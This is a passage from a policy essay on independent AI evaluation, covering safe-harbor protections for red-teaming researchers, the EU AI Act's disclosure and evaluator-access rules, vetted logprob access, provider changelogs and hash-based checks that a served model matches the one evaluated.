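In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' own access programs couldn't replace independent research, because the companies pick the participants. They instead asked companies to make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith.

Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers and not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal suspensions. To keep abusers from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, and could require everyone to follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

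Carlini's group, one of two that measured OpenAI's models in 2024, had OpenAI's permission for its extraction, but a less well-known group might not have gotten an answer. OpenAI's business terms forbid model extraction and other attempts to discover the underlying components of its services, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its services. Both companies promise not to take legal action against security researchers who report software flaws under their disclosure policies, but measuring a model's width or checking whether a provider has quietly replaced a model may not count as reporting a flaw.

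Account suspension is probably a more common danger than legal action, since a large evaluation can look like distillation. If the provider suspends a researcher's account halfway through a study, the researcher loses the study.

A safe harbor protects people who use an interface, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep the interface open. If OpenAI removed logprobs from every model, a promise not to punish people for studying them would be useless. A safe harbor is therefore most useful when the company also commits to which outputs will remain available.

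### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models to disclose many of the facts that outsiders try to infer, though mostly not to the public. A provider has to document each model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and data, and the computing power used to train it, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The act entitles companies that build products on the model to a shorter set of documents. These also cover architecture and number of parameters, but a voluntary code of practice lets providers give a size range instead of an exact count. The public gets a summary of the training content.

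European officials can therefore ask for a number that independent researchers have estimated at anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion, but they have to keep it confidential.

The act is less direct about evaluators. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the act itself doesn't give independent researchers a right to access them. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026.

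The code of practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. Access includes the models' reasoning, where available, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. Under a limited safe harbor, they promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for what they find and publish, provided the evaluators act responsibly. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

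As written, these commitments answer several of the objections to the agreements of late 2026. Their weak point is the word "adequate", because the company makes the first judgment of how many evaluators are enough. They also protect only evaluators the company has accepted, so a graduate student who studies the model through an ordinary account is not covered.

### Middle courses

A provider doesn't have to choose between leaving every endpoint open and admitting a dozen people to its offices.

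A provider could give logprobs to vetted users. This would be a smaller version of Bucknall and Trager's research API, though open to perhaps thousands of people instead of dozens. A university could confirm that an applicant is a real researcher with a real project, so the provider wouldn't have to judge whether it liked the project. The security risk would be modest, because twenty logprobs at a time reveal little about a model's width, and a vetted researcher would have little reason to extract the width if the provider could supply it. The main drawback is the administrative work. The program would also exclude some honest people who have no institution to vouch for them, as most access programs do.

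Providers could also publish version changes and a few basic facts. A useful changelog would give every set of weights its own name and record when the provider changed the weights, the number format or the hidden instructions, but it wouldn't need to list every new chip. Together AI's changelog, which confirmed one of the changes that B3IT detected, already does part of this.

Providers could disclose basic facts such as a model's width, approximate total size and tokenizer vocabulary. They object that this would help competitors and make attacks easier. Both objections are weak for facts as coarse as a size range, which providers' business customers in Europe can already request. The case against disclosing the tokenizer's vocabulary is stronger, because it can reveal what data a company collected.

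A company could publish a dishonest log of changes, so outsiders would still need some way to test it. Checking these logs is perhaps the best remaining use for logprobs and text-based change detection. An unexplained change in test results is hard to interpret when the provider publishes nothing, but if the provider reported no changes that week, outsiders can ask it to explain the discrepancy.

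Verifiable signatures would show whether the served model is the same as the inspected one. Finlayson's signature could help, but it needs logprobs and covers only the last part of the model. A more complete method would use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if even one number in the file changes. An embedded evaluator would publish the hash of the weights it had tested. A trusted execution environment on the provider's chips would certify the hash of the weights it was running, and anyone could compare the two hashes without learning anything about the weights.

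The hash would have to cover the hidden instructions and safety filters too, or a provider could change the model's behavior without changing the hash. Frequent small updates would each produce a new hash, and someone would have to decide which were minor enough for the old safety results to still apply. A match would let customers confirm that METR's report was about the model they were using, without having to trust METR or Anthropic, but it would not show how good the evaluation was.
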